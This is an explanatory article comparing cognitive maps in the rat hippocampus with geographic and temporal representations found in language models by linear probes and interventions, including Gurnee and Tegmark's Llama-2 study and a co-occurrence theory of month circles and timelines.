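# Maps of space and time in transformers and in the hippocampus

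## Cognitive maps in the brain and internal representations in transformers

A cognitive map is an internal representation of how places or items relate to one another that supports inferences beyond direct experience, such as a new shortcut. The term comes from experiments on rats in the 1940s. Neuroscientists later tied it to the hippocampal formation, which serves memory and navigation. This formation consists of the hippocampus, a curved structure deep in the temporal lobe, along with the entorhinal cortex and adjoining areas. In the 2020s researchers began to look for something similar inside transformers, the neural networks behind large language models. Although these networks learn mostly by predicting text, researchers have recovered latitudes, dates and board positions from their internal activity. It is harder to determine whether that amounts to a map in the neuroscientists' sense,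 and the answer depends on what a representation must do to count as one.

### Tolman's rats

Edward Tolman, a psychologist at Berkeley, argued against colleagues who explained maze learning as the strengthening of links between stimuli and responses. On their account, the sights and smells at a junction trigger whichever turn led the rat to food on earlier runs. Tolman compared this to a telephone switchboard. He thought the brain worked more like a map room, where incoming sensations help build a tentative map of the surroundings and the map determines which way the animal goes.

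Some of his evidence came from rats that learned without reward. In Blodgett's 1929 experiment, one group ran a maze for six days without finding food, and their errors hardly fell. When food appeared on the seventh day, their errors dropped abruptly, so the rats must have already learned much of the layout. Spence and Lippitt, at Iowa, let rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty run a Y-shaped maze with food at the end of the left arm and water at the end of the right. Later they made some of the rats hungry and the others thirsty. On the first trial after that, the hungry rats tended to go left and the thirsty ones right, although the only reward for either turn had been a return to the living cage.

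These results suggest that rats learn where things are, but they don't show how broad that knowledge is. Tolman distinguished a strip map, which holds a single route to the goal and is useless once that route is blocked, from a comprehensive map, which lets the animal find a new way from a new starting point. Only a rat with a comprehensive map should be able to take a shortcut it has never used. The best-known test of this is now called the sunburst maze, which Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish described in 1946 in *Studies in Spatial Learning. I. Orientation and the Short-Cut*. They taught 56 rats to cross a round table and follow a runway with several right-angled turns to a food box. Then they blocked the runway and offered 18 new paths fanning out from the table. Of the 53 rats that chose a path, 19 (36%) took the one that pointed almost straight at the old location of the food, compared with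 about 8% expected by chance.

Tolman's sunburst maze result has not replicated well. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* (Duvelle and Grieves, 2026) reviewed 47 experiments from 13 published studies and found shortcutting above chance in only 17% of the experiments. Animals more often chose paths next to the old route (32%) or showed no preference (26%). The original set-up also had a lamp behind the food, so a rat could have headed for the light without using a map. Rats in the later experiments almost never did this, which weakens the objection, but Tolman's team never moved the lamp away from the food, so it can't be ruled out. People may rely more on such cues. In *Failure to demonstrate short-cutting in a replication and extension* (Wilson and Wilson, 2018), human volunteers in a virtual copy of the maze with nothing distinctive near the goal did not choose the most direct corridor.

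The sunburst maze is poor evidence that rats have comprehensive maps, but it illustrates well what such a map would be for. It also shows how many simpler strategies can lead to the same choice. Whether Tolman believed in map-like mental representations is also disputed. Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, argues that he was continuing a debate among behaviourists, and that later psychologists attributed their own theory to him.

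### The map in the hippocampus

Recordings of single neurons led to the stronger claim that the brain contains a map and that it can be located. In 1971 John O'Keefe and John Dostrovsky reported neurons in the rat hippocampus that fired only when the animal was in one region of its environment. O'Keefe named them place cells. In *The Hippocampus as a Cognitive Map* (1978), he and Lynn Nadel proposed that these cells were part of the map Tolman had postulated. The main reason, according to *The mosaic structure of the mammalian cognitive map* (Jeffery, 2024), is that a place cell keeps firing in its region whichever way the rat faces, and even when the lighting changes or landmarks are missing, so it is unlikely to be responding to one particular sight. According to *From A to Z* (2012), O'Keefe and Nadel also suggested that the same map provides the spatial framework for human memories of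 specific events.

Take a rat that leaves its nest in the dark, walks three metres north along a wall, turns, walks four metres east and finds some seeds. It then runs straight home across the open floor, along a line it has never walked. One way to manage this is path integration: the animal updates an estimate of its position by adding up its own movements. If p is the estimated position and v the velocity over a short interval Δt, then

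p(t + Δt) = p(t) + v(t)Δt

With the nest at (0, 0), the sum at the seeds is (4, 3), in metres east and north. The way home is the reverse vector, (−4, −3), with a length of √(16 + 9) = 5 metres. Small errors in each step also add up. *Hippocampal firing fields anchored to a moving object predict homing direction* (2023) reports that mice returning to a home base in the dark missed it by more after longer searches. It reports no significant relation between search length and error in the light, where landmarks could correct the estimate.

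As the rat travels, its place cells fire in turn, one near the nest, another at the corner, another at the seeds. Neuroscientists found grid cells in 2005 in the medial entorhinal cortex, one of the main sources of input to the hippocampus. Unlike the rat's place cells, each grid cell fires at many locations, arranged in a regular hexagonal lattice across the floor. The even spacing suggests that the lattice comes from tracking movement. Some researchers have proposed that grid cells are the brain's path integrator, though Jeffery thinks the process is probably more widely distributed. *Grid cells accurately track movement during path integration-based navigation* (2025) cites lesion studies showing that the medial entorhinal cortex contributes to navigation by path integration.

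*How to build a cognitive map* (Whittington, McCaffary and colleagues, 2022) compares place cells to a separate name for every location and grid cells to a coordinate system. With names alone, an animal planning a route has to search from neighbour to neighbour, and each new location requires a new cell. Coordinates let the animal find a direction immediately by subtracting one position from another, and they can represent new locations without additional cells. However, the grid pattern repeats, so one lattice alone cannot identify a location.

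When a rat is moved to a different building, its place cells remap. Some fall silent, others become active, and two cells that used to fire in neighboring places may now fire far apart. *Hippocampal Remapping and Its Entorhinal Origin* (2018) reviews recordings by Fyhn and colleagues in two laboratory rooms, where the lattices of nearby grid cells shifted and rotated together, so the cells' firing locations kept their positions relative to one another. The entorhinal cortex therefore supplies information about distances and borders that the animal can reuse across environments, while the hippocampus produces a code specific to each environment. Head direction cells, each of which fires when the animal faces a particular way, provide a third signal, the sense of direction. They are part of a wider circuit that includes the thalamus.

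The rat could get home using only a single running total of its movements, without knowing anything about the floor in between, so the run home does not prove that it has a map. Duvelle and Grieves list such a running total among the simpler explanations for shortcuts in the sunburst maze. A harder test would be whether the rat can go directly from the seeds to a water bowl it found on a separate outing from the nest, because it must then hold both locations in one frame and compare them.

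Neuroscientists also disagree about how map-like the hippocampal map is. When experimenters stretch a familiar box, the firing fields of place cells and grid cells move with the walls, but only about half as far. Jeffery concludes from this and much other evidence that the map is a mosaic of overlapping fragments, some more metric than others. Rolls (2026), in *Hippocampal Revolutions*, raises a more basic objection, based largely on his own recordings. In monkeys that walked freely around a laboratory, many hippocampal neurons responded to the spot the monkey was looking at and hardly at all to where it stood. With the curtains drawn and the lights off, these responses remained accurate for only a few minutes. Rolls regards the primate hippocampus mainly as a memory for events. Both critics accept that place cells exist in rodents, and the dispute is about what those cells are part of.

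When a rat first explores two identical boxes joined by a corridor, its grid cells fire alike in both. After the rat has learned how the boxes connect, a single firing pattern covers the whole space, although each box looks the same as before. The cells now fire differently in places that look alike, depending on what surrounds them. Whittington and colleagues argue that learning to predict sequences of observations is enough to discover such hidden positions, because places that look the same lead to different observations next. Language models also get most of their training by predicting sequences.

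### How a transformer processes a sentence

A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "The rat ran back to its" might be six tokens. The network looks up each token in a table to get a vector, which is a list of numbers, several thousand long in a large model. Successive layers, often dozens of them, then revise these vectors. A token's vector at a given layer is called its activation at that layer. By the middle layers, the activation at "rat" may carry information about rodents and about the word's role as the subject of the sentence.

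Within each layer, the attention step moves information between tokens. The network multiplies every activation by three learned matrices to give each token a query, a key and a value. To update the activation at "its", the network compares the query there with the keys at that token and all earlier ones, converts the match scores into weights that sum to one, and uses them to compute a weighted sum of the values. If the key at "rat" matches best, most of what arrives at "its" comes from "rat", and the activation at "its" now contains something about the owner. This resembles a memory lookup that returns a blend of the best matches. A layer runs many of these lookups in parallel, in units called attention heads, and a small feed-forward network then processes each token's activation separately. Each step adds its result to the existing activation, so information from early layers can persist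 to the end.

Comparing a query with a key ignores word order, so transformers use position encodings to supply it. Some models add a vector for "first", "second" and so on to the tokens before the first layer. Others rotate queries and keys by an angle that grows with position, so that the match score depends on how far apart two tokens are. A transformer is therefore given each token's position in the text, whereas a rat in the dark has to work out where it is.

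The network converts the final activation at "its" into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, with "nest" perhaps at 0.4 and "hole" at 0.1. During training, the loss is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the true next token. An optimiser adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this over trillions of tokens in current models. Nobody supplies coordinates or dates as separate targets. If the activation at "Lisbon" encodes a latitude, that is because encoding it helped with prediction or was a by-product of something that did.

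### Probes and interventions

Researchers look for such quantities with a linear probe, which is a linear regression or classifier that they fit to activations. Say that a researcher has n city names with known latitudes and longitudes. She runs each name through the network, records the activation at one layer, and stacks the vectors into a matrix A with n rows and d columns, where d is the length of an activation. The true coordinates form a matrix Y with n rows and two columns. After subtracting the mean of each column, she looks for the weights W that minimise

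‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

This is ridge regression, and it has an exact solution:

Ŵ = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY

Here I is the identity matrix. The first term of the minimised quantity is the squared error. The second penalises large weights, and the researcher sets its strength λ, usually by trying several values on held-out data. The penalty matters because d can exceed n, and a regression with more weights than examples can match its training data perfectly by fitting chance patterns. For the same reason, the probe must be scored on cities that were not used to fit it. The usual score, R², is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average coordinate.

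A high score shows that a linear readout can recover the quantity from the activation, but it doesn't show that the network does so. Suppose an activation has two numbers, a and b, and the later layers use only a, while b happens to track latitude. The probe will recover latitude even though changing b would not affect any prediction. Real activations have thousands of dimensions, so they have plenty of room for unused information like this. The probe may also rely on a correlated quantity. If the network records only which country a city belongs to, a probe can place every city at the center of its country and still score well across the globe. Probes can also decode a surprising amount from large collections of random features, so a careful study fits the same probe to an untrained network for comparison.

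Researchers can test whether the network uses the information with an intervention called ablation, in which they remove something from the network and see how the output changes. They can set a whole component to zero or to its average value, or erase one direction from an activation h by computing h − (h·w)w, where w is a unit vector, such as a direction found by a probe. If predictions about geography then get worse and other predictions do not, that is evidence that the network uses the information. The test can give a false positive, because the edit may push the network into states that never occur in normal operation and so cause damage that has little to do with latitude. It can also give a false negative if a second copy of the information elsewhere in the network hides the effect.

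Activation patching replaces an activation instead of removing it. The researcher runs the model on "The rat ran back to its" and "The bee flew back to its", copies the activation at "bee" from some layer of the second run into the matching position in the first, and runs the remaining layers. If the favoured next word changes from "nest" to "hive", the copied vector carried information that later layers use. A related method adds a multiple of a probe's direction to an activation and checks whether the output shifts as the probe implies, for example from a northern city towards a southern one. A specific change that the researcher predicted is far better evidence than general disruption of the output.

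### Four questions about any supposed map

A probe can settle whether the information is decodable, given held-out data and sensible baselines. The discovery of place cells was much the same type of evidence, since O'Keefe and Dostrovsky observed a relation between cell firing and the animal's position.

Testing whether a network uses a representation requires interventions, which play the role that lesions play in neuroscience. One behaviour may depend on the representation while another does not, so any answer should name the behaviour.

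*Is the representation organised as a map that supports new inferences?* A probe can recover coordinates for each city, and those coordinates can even influence the output, without the network ever combining two of them. Testing for a map requires asking for a relation between two items that training never presented together. This is hard to arrange with language models because a training set of trillions of tokens may well contain a sentence stating the relation, and the model could recall that sentence instead of inferring the relation.

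Three features would suggest that a transformer computes its map the way the hippocampus is thought to: a position estimate that changes by adding up movements, a periodic code like that of grid cells, and a structure that stays the same across environments while the code for particular places reorganises. *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect differences. It argues that much of an animal's grid and hippocampal circuitry is in place before the animal has navigated anywhere, and movement then calibrates it to the world, whereas generative models learn mainly from data that others have selected. A network could hold a usable map of Europe without any of this machinery, for example by retrieving a stored position for each city name.

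## A map of the world and a timeline of history in Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract a map of the world from Llama-2, Meta's family of language models. They fitted linear probes to the activations for place names and recovered latitudes and longitudes well enough to plot recognisable continents. The same method recovered the dates of people, books and news events. The paper started a debate over whether a network trained only on text can contain a map, or whether the probes had found something less than a map.

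### What the probes recovered

Gurnee and Tegmark compiled six lists of names, three of places and three of people or events with dates. The historical figures died between 1000 BC and AD 2000. The songs, films and books came out between 1950 and 2020, and the New York Times headlines were published between 2010 and 2020. The world list includes cities, lakes, islands and buildings, but leaves out places whose Wikipedia articles had fewer than 5,000 views in three years.

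They ran each name through the network, saved every layer's activation at the name's last token, and fitted ridge regressions to predict the coordinates or the date from those activations. The table gives R² on names held out from the fitting, at a layer 60% of the way through the network. The two models have 7 billion and 70 billion parameters (adjustable weights).

| Dataset | Names | 7B, linear probe | 70B, linear probe | 70B, nonlinear probe |
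|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| US places | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| Headlines | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

The nonlinear probe is a small neural network that can find encodings a linear probe would miss, but for the 70B model it adds at most 0.015 to the score, and it does worse than the linear probe on New York. A weighted sum of the activations therefore recovers nearly all the information about place and date that the more flexible probe can. New York scores lowest, probably because few texts mention the schools, bridges and housing projects that make up its list.

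Larger models scored higher on every list. Gurnee and Tegmark also probed Pythia, a family of research models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and found that Llama-2 scored much higher. They suspect this is because Llama-2 was trained on 2 trillion tokens and Pythia on only 300 billion. In both families, R² climbs through the first half of the layers and then levels off, so the network seems to assemble information about a place gradually after reading its name.

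Llama-2 encodes a place's coordinates whether or not the prompt asks for them. Adding a question such as "What is the latitude and longitude of" before the name made almost no difference to the probe's scores. Putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores considerably, and writing the name in capitals lowered them somewhat. For headlines, a probe at the full stop did better than one at the last word, which suggests that the network summarizes the sentence there.

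### Does the network store only countries?

A network that records only which country a place is in could still give a probe a high score, an objection that Gurnee and Tegmark raise against their own result. Suppose such a network gives each country c its own direction u_c in activation space, of length one and at right angles to the others. The activation h for any French place contains u_France, and nothing in it separates Lyon from Marseille. A probe can still learn the weights

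w = Σ φ_c u_c

where φ_c is the latitude of the centre of country c. For any French place, w·h = φ_France, although the network has stored no latitude at all.

To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark refitted the probe once for each country, leaving out all the places in that country. If the network stored only countries, then with France left out, no training example would contain u_France. Ridge regression would give that direction no weight, so the probe would put every French place near the average location of the training data.

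They scored the predictions by proximity error, which is the share of places whose predicted positions lie closer to the target's true position than the target's own prediction does. Guessing gives an error of 0.5. For the 70B model, the average error was 0.071 when the probe had trained on other places in the same country and 0.164 when it had trained on none. The probe tended to place a country left out of its training data in the right direction but at the wrong position.

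Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence for a real map. They suggest that the network has its own coordinates and the probe memorises how to convert them into degrees. But broader categories could produce the same result. If the network also has features for Western Europe and the Mediterranean, the probe can use Spain and Italy to learn where those regions are, and then place France approximately without having been trained on it. They accept that the test cannot rule out this explanation.

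Leaving out a US state raised the error from 0.121 to 0.188, which shows some geometry below the level of countries. Leaving out a New York borough raised it from 0.262 to 0.433, not far from guessing. The error rose much less for dates. It went from 0.115 to 0.119 for historical figures when a century was left out, and from 0.105 to 0.122 for songs, films and books when a decade was left out. Dates are an easier test because a missing century usually has a known century on either side, so the probe only has to interpolate.

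One way to reduce the probe's contribution is to do almost no fitting. Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, worked with embeddings, the single vectors that commercial models from companies such as OpenAI and Google return for a whole text. They chose a few pairs of examples from opposite ends of a scale, such as the earliest and latest texts in a collection, and summed the differences:

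d = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)

They then ranked the other texts by the cosine of the angle between each text's vector and d, and report that these rankings recover meaningful chronological and geographic order. A handful of pairs doesn't contain enough information to locate each country, so the order must already be in the embeddings. But a hierarchy of regions and periods could still produce this order.

### Neurons for place and date

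To find out whether the network uses the information the probe extracts, Gurnee and Tegmark looked for individual neurons in the feed-forward layers whose input or output weights point in nearly the same direction as a probe. They found several whose activity tracks location or date across both cities and landmarks. These neurons learned only from next-token prediction, so their sensitivity to place and date can't come from the probe's training on coordinates.

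Their most direct experiment concerns one neuron in layer 19 of Llama-2-7b, whose activity has a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. They gave the model a title and its creator followed by "was written in 19", so that the next token would be the digit for the decade. Then they held the neuron's activity at a chosen value on every token, and repeated this over a range of values. For a famous song, film and book, changing the value changed the decade the model predicted. They did the same with nine other neurons in the layer for comparison.

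The output moves along the scale the neuron is supposed to encode, but the experiment covers only three works and one neuron in the smallest Llama-2 model. The neuron might just make one digit more likely than another late in the computation, without altering a date that the network could compare with other dates.

The evidence that the model uses its spatial neurons is weaker. Gurnee and Tegmark set two of them to zero, one at a time, and listed the ten passages in which the model's predictions suffered most. For one neuron, nearly all were descriptions of climate. For the other, half were phrases such as "one of the oldest cities in", where the next word was "Europe". Zeroing neurons that carry a rough location would have this effect, but a list of the ten worst cases doesn't show the average effect or how many unrelated predictions also got worse. The experiment also didn't change where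 the model placed a city, whereas pinning the time neuron changed the decade in which it placed a song. Gurnee and Tegmark only conjecture that these pieces belong to a fuller model of the world that the network uses for inference.

### Older maps from text, and Marcus's objection

Researchers had recovered rough maps from text long before Llama-2. In *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, Louwerse and Zwaan (2009) studied the names of 50 large US cities in articles from three newspapers. They counted which words occurred in which paragraphs, compressed the counts into 300 numbers per word, and measured how similar each pair of cities was. They then used a standard scaling method to place similar cities close together on a plane. With text from the Wall Street Journal, positions on the two axes correlated with true longitude at 0.61 and true latitude at 0.32. For 28 students in Memphis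 who marked the same cities on paper, the correlations were 0.81 and 0.83. Because the scaling method uses only similarities, it cannot determine whether north and south are reversed.

*Spatial Representations Without Spatial Computations* (Gatti, Marelli and colleagues, 2022) got round that limit by comparing the vector for each city with the vectors for "north", "south", "east" and "west". The resulting text-derived coordinates for 25 European capitals explained 24% of the variation in latitude and 10% in longitude. The researchers also asked 43 Italian students which of two Italian cities was further north. True latitude better predicted whether the students were right, but text-derived latitude better predicted how fast they answered. Gatti and colleagues infer that people's cognitive maps come partly from language, without any dedicated spatial system.

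The closest precursor to the Llama-2 study, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard, 2021), found much less geographic information in language models. It probed several models, including BERT and GPT-2, for the coordinates of 3,527 cities. The average error was 2,500 to 5,000 kilometres, so the probes could place a city on the right continent but do little more. Word2Vec, an older method that assigns each word one fixed vector, did about as well. Larger models usually did better than smaller ones of the same type, which fits Gurnee and Tegmark's explanation that the earlier models were too small. The largest model tested had 345 million parameters.

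In *Do LMs Represent Space and Time?*, Ruder found the map in Llama-2 unsurprising given this history and asked for comparisons with older models on established tasks. The request is fair, because if simple word statistics already place cities roughly, a language model's map isn't of much interest unless it is more accurate or more useful.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of language models, made a stronger objection. Without disputing the numbers, he argued that "correlations aren't causal, semantic models" and pointed to the many North American cities that the published plot places in the Atlantic Ocean. To him, a map is something a system can use to answer new questions, such as whether Newark lies off the US coast.

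His collaborator Ernest Davis proposed asking the model for the distance between a city that the probe puts in the ocean and a city that the probe places correctly. If the model uses the recovered positions, its answer should be wrong in the way the misplaced point implies. Davis expected that it would not be. The test is a good one, but a negative result would be hard to interpret. The misplaced point depends on both the network and the probe, and the results for held-out countries suggest that the probe memorises the conversion into degrees. The network might therefore represent the city's position correctly even though the probe misplaces it.

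Davis also noted that the map treats longitude as a line from −180 to 180 degrees, with no sign that the two ends meet. This is a consequence of what the probe had to predict. jacob_drori (2024), in *There is a globe in your LLM*, instead fitted linear probes to Llama-2 for positions in three dimensions. With latitude φ and longitude λ, and the Earth's radius as the unit, these are

x = cos φ cos λ, y = cos φ sin λ, z = sin φ

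Points on either side of the 180-degree meridian have almost the same x, y and z coordinates, and the probes recovered a globe. This answers the objection about longitude, but a commenter replied that simple co-occurrence statistics might yield a globe too. The result also doesn't show whether the model uses this representation.

### Do models use the coordinates?

In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) set out to run the missing causal test on two smaller models, GPT-Neo and DeBERTa. They fitted probes for latitude and longitude, then used the gradient of the probes' error to adjust a city's activation. Some adjustments moved the activation toward one the probes would read as the city's true position, and others moved it further away. GPT-Neo then had to complete a sentence saying which country the city was in.

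Improving the coordinates raised accuracy by only 0.0018, while degrading them reduced it to nearly zero. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model was already close to its best. But taking 80 steps away from the right answer can push an activation far outside its normal range, so the collapse may reflect general damage. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025), a philosophy paper, adds that GPT-Neo learned to predict text, so the right measure is the probability it gives an answer, not whether the answer is true.

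A more specific test in the same study moved Tokyo's activation towards the coordinates of Buenos Aires. A classifier reading GPT-Neo's last layer then gave higher scores to Argentina and Brazil and lower ones to Japan and China, although Japan still scored higher than Argentina. The scores would shift in this direction whether the network stores a map or only each city's country. If it stores only countries, the probe's latitude and longitude directions are weighted sums of country features, and moving south and west along them strengthens the features for South America. To tell the two apart, an experimenter would have to move a city's activation towards another location in the same country and check an answer that depends on the new position.

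Willison (2025) describes a test that uses coordinates instead of place names, in which models were asked whether each point on a grid of latitudes and longitudes was land or water. The original post, *How does a blind model see the earth*, plots the answers as maps. The smallest model in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 series answered "land" everywhere, and a rough shape began to appear in the answers of one three times the size. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash produced one of the better maps. Few of these grid points can have appeared in training with the answer attached, so the larger models must generalise from places they have read about. This is some evidence that they have usable geographic knowledge, but it doesn't show how they get from the coordinates to the answer, or whether they rely on the directions that probes find.

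Questions about the direction from one city to another come closer to what Davis had in mind. People make a characteristic error on these questions. Louwerse and Zwaan recount that participants in a 1978 experiment misjudged whether Reno, Nevada, is west of San Diego, California. It is, although Nevada as a whole lies east of California. *Distortions in Judged Spatial Relations in Large Language Models* (2024) tested three models on 14 questions about direction, half of which contained traps of this kind. GPT-4 got 55% right, GPT-3.5 47% and Llama-2 45%, and all three did significantly worse on the questions with traps. The test was small and the models are now old, but probes find a good map of the United States in Llama-2, and a system that simply compared two stored positions should not be misled by state borders.

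Supplying the positions does not always help. *Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models* (2026) gave models the coordinates, distances and bearings they needed, defined "close" and "far", then asked multiple-choice questions. Qwen3-8B did best on distance, with 66.7% accuracy where guessing gives 33%. Some errors on distance and direction therefore come from failing to reason with the numbers, and would occur even with a perfect internal map.

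Interventions on newer models have mostly tested spatial language rather than stored geography. In *Exploring Geographic Relative Space in Large Language Models through Activation Patching*, De Sabbata, Baiju and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemma 2 2B sentences that placed each of 249 British towns either "near" a city or at a stated distance from one, from five miles to a thousand. They then copied activations from the "near" sentence into the one with the stated distance. This had the strongest effect in the early layers at the end of the number, such as at "hundred" in "two hundred miles", and a weaker, more scattered effect at "miles from". They call these results preliminary. The results show where the model processes a stated distance, but the experiment does not test whether the model uses the town's location.

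*Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a three-dimensional subspace for the positions of objects in described scenes. Adding its directions to the activation at the last token before the answer changed the answer as intended in 446 of 600 cases. The success rate was 100% for "above", "below" and "left", but 5% for "behind". Because the change comes just before the model answers, it may make the word "left" more likely without moving any object in an internal scene.

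The models studied in *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) seem to have several partial spatial codes, each tied to a kind of question, rather than a single map. The paper used sparse autoencoders to look for features shared between spatial tasks. These are auxiliary networks that re-express an activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. The paper reports features for compass directions and for ranges of coordinates, but only 12–18% of the features overlap between types of task. If the models used a single map for all spatial questions, different tasks should draw on the same features.

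The accuracy of a model's geography also varies by region. In *Understanding the Geospatial Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (2025), models reconstructed real routes less accurately in Africa, the Middle East, South America, South Asia and Oceania than in Europe, North America and Southeast Asia. GPT-4.1 was an exception, doing unusually well in South Asia, mostly on hiking trails in Bhutan. *ListQA* (2026), a test of factual recall, found every model family weakest on African and Asian content, though 78% of its questions concern North America. A good average R² can hide such differences, especially because Gurnee and Tegmark took their places from English Wikipedia, which favours English-speaking countries.

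Some researchers now build location into the model instead of leaving it to emerge from text. Coordinates written as digits do not show a network which places are close together, so *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) feeds the model a continuous encoding of location and trains it to describe places, including places in areas it has not seen. When probed after this training, the model's hidden states look more spatially organised. Better accuracy may not reduce geographic bias, since *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) notes that such location encoders increased both in earlier benchmarks.

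## How word statistics produce circles, timelines and maps

Linear probes can recover coordinates and dates from Llama-2's activations, although nobody taught the model either. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) argue that these maps come from how often words appear near one another, and they derive the maps' shape mathematically. Their theory doesn't depend on the transformer architecture. Several theories of grid cells use very similar mathematics, so we can say fairly exactly what the maps in transformers and in the brain have in common.

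### From co-occurrence counts to a circle of months

Take a large body of text and count how often each pair of words appears within 16 words of each other. Let P_ij be the share of all such pairs made up of words i and j, and P_i the overall share of word i. If the two words had nothing to do with each other, P_ij would equal P_iP_j. The normalised co-occurrence matrix measures the departure from this:

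M_ij = (P_ij − P_iP_j) / ½(P_ij + P_iP_j)

An entry is zero for unrelated words and positive for words that appear together more often than chance. If a pair appears together three times as often as chance, its entry is (3 − 1)/2 = 1.

Word2Vec learns its vectors from such counts alone. Training it is approximately the same as choosing a vector w for each word so that the dot product of w_i and w_j comes as close as possible to M_ij. The solution uses the eigenvectors of M. An eigenvector φ is a list of numbers, one per word, that the matrix only rescales, so that Mφ = λφ, where the number λ is its eigenvalue. The k-th coordinate of word i is then

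w_i,k = φ_k(i) √|λ_k|

An embedding with d coordinates keeps the d eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues and drops the rest.

The theory's main assumption is that, for two words on the same scale, such as months or years, M_ij depends only on the distance between them. March and May should therefore be as strongly associated as August and October. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry, because shifting both words by the same amount leaves M_ij unchanged.

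Sines and cosines follow directly. Number the months m = 0 to 11, and let C(s) be the association between months that are s months apart. Multiplying M by a cosine wave with n cycles per year gives, for month m,

Σ C(s) cos(2πn(m + s)/12) = [Σ C(s) cos(2πns/12)] cos(2πnm/12)

where the sums run over all 12 separations. The sine terms cancel because C is the same s months ahead as s months back. The wave comes back multiplied by a constant, so it is an eigenvector. The sine wave of the same frequency has the same eigenvalue. Plotting the once-a-year cosine against the once-a-year sine puts the months on a circle, with December next to January and July opposite it.

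How much the circle stands out depends on how C falls with distance. In Wikipedia the association between months decays roughly exponentially, as exp(−|Δx|/σ), plus smaller contributions from going round the year the other way or more than once. Here the whole year has length 2, so one month is 1/6. If the year is divided very finely, the squared amplitude of the waves with n cycles is

a_n² = 2σ/(1 + σ²π²n²)

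Suppose σ = 0.5, so the exponential falls to 37% over three months. The table gives the squared amplitudes from this formula and from the exact version for 12 months. The last column uses the exact version and counts the cosine and sine together.

| Cycles per year | Fine division | Twelve months | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.288 | 0.298 | 55.9% |
| 2 | 0.092 | 0.102 | 19.1% |
| 3 | 0.043 | 0.054 | 10.1% |
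| 4 | 0.025 | 0.036 | 6.8% |
| 5 | 0.016 | 0.029 | 5.5% |
| 6 | 0.011 | 0.028 | 2.6% |

The once-a-year waves have about three times the variance of the twice-a-year waves, so a plot of the two leading directions shows a circle. January and July have the same position on the twice-a-year waves. Adding one of the twice-a-year waves as a third dimension bends the circle up and down twice, into a saddle shape.

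### Timelines, maps and linear probes

Unlike months, years lie on a scale with two separate ends, so the eigenvectors are still sines and cosines but don't have to complete a whole number of cycles. With σ = 0.5, the leading component completes about 0.73 of a cycle between the earliest and latest year, and the next completes about 1.1. Plotting these two components against each other gives an open horseshoe, and the weaker, higher-frequency components add ripples to it.

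A linear probe can recover the date because any coordinate is a weighted sum of these sine and cosine waves, and the probe can find the weights. Karkada and colleagues prove this for scales whose ends join. By their formula, a probe using only the slowest frequency explains 61% of the variance in position along a finely divided scale. With five frequencies it explains 89%, and with ten 94%. Maps need more components because they have waves in every direction. The bound on the squared error falls as 1/r for a timeline and 1/√r for a map, where r is the number of components, so halving the bound takes about twice as many components for a timeline and four times as many for a map.

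This may also explain why the probes in Llama-2 could roughly place a country even when trained on none of its cities. Slow waves vary smoothly across borders, so a probe fitted to neighbouring countries would partly work for the missing one, though the theory doesn't rule out a hierarchy of regions as the explanation.

### Tests on Wikipedia and on Gemma

Karkada and colleagues computed embeddings for the 25,000 most frequent words in English Wikipedia and compared them with the activations of Gemma 2 2B. In both, the months formed a circle and the years from 1700 to 2020 formed an open curve, and these shapes were close to the predicted ones. The researchers estimated the predictions' few free parameters from the co-occurrence counts.

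The departures from the theory have specific causes. The curve of years has kinks at the two world wars because Wikipedia covers those years so heavily that they are not interchangeable with others. The word "May" sits off the circle in the word embeddings because it is also a verb. When Gemma processes the prompt "The month of the year is May", the word gradually moves onto the circle over the layers. Gemma also splits years into digits, so 1735 and 1835 have similar activations regardless of their history.

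The geographic test is looser. The 48 contiguous US states don't lie on an even lattice, so the researchers calculated the eigenvectors numerically, assuming that association decays exponentially with the distance between state centres. The leading patterns in the word embeddings, in Gemma and in a text-embedding model vary slowly across the country in much the same way. For Gemma, they left out the strongest pattern, which mainly separated states with two-token names from the others. They chose the decay rate by eye, though they report that the patterns hardly depend on it.

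The proofs apply to word embeddings, so the evidence for Gemma is the resemblance between its representations and those embeddings. The experiments also don't intervene on Gemma's activations, so they don't test whether it uses the circle or the map to answer questions.

### Why the circle survives without its own evidence

To test whether the circle of months depends on sentences that mention two months, Karkada and colleagues set every month-to-month entry of the Wikipedia matrix to zero, as if the months appeared together no more often than chance. They describe this as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur, but they changed only the matrix, not the text. Embeddings with 1,000 coordinates still put the months on a circle in the right order, and the dot products between the months came close to the deleted values.

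The explanation is that many other words carry the same information. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the reverse. The researchers model this with a latent variable, a quantity that never appears in the text but influences which words do. If t is the time of year and word i is most common at time t_i, then

P(i | t) = P(i)(1 + g(t − t_i))

where g is highest at zero and falls away symmetrically. Averaging over the year gives a co-occurrence that depends only on t_i − t_j, so translation symmetry follows from the model and no longer needs to be assumed.

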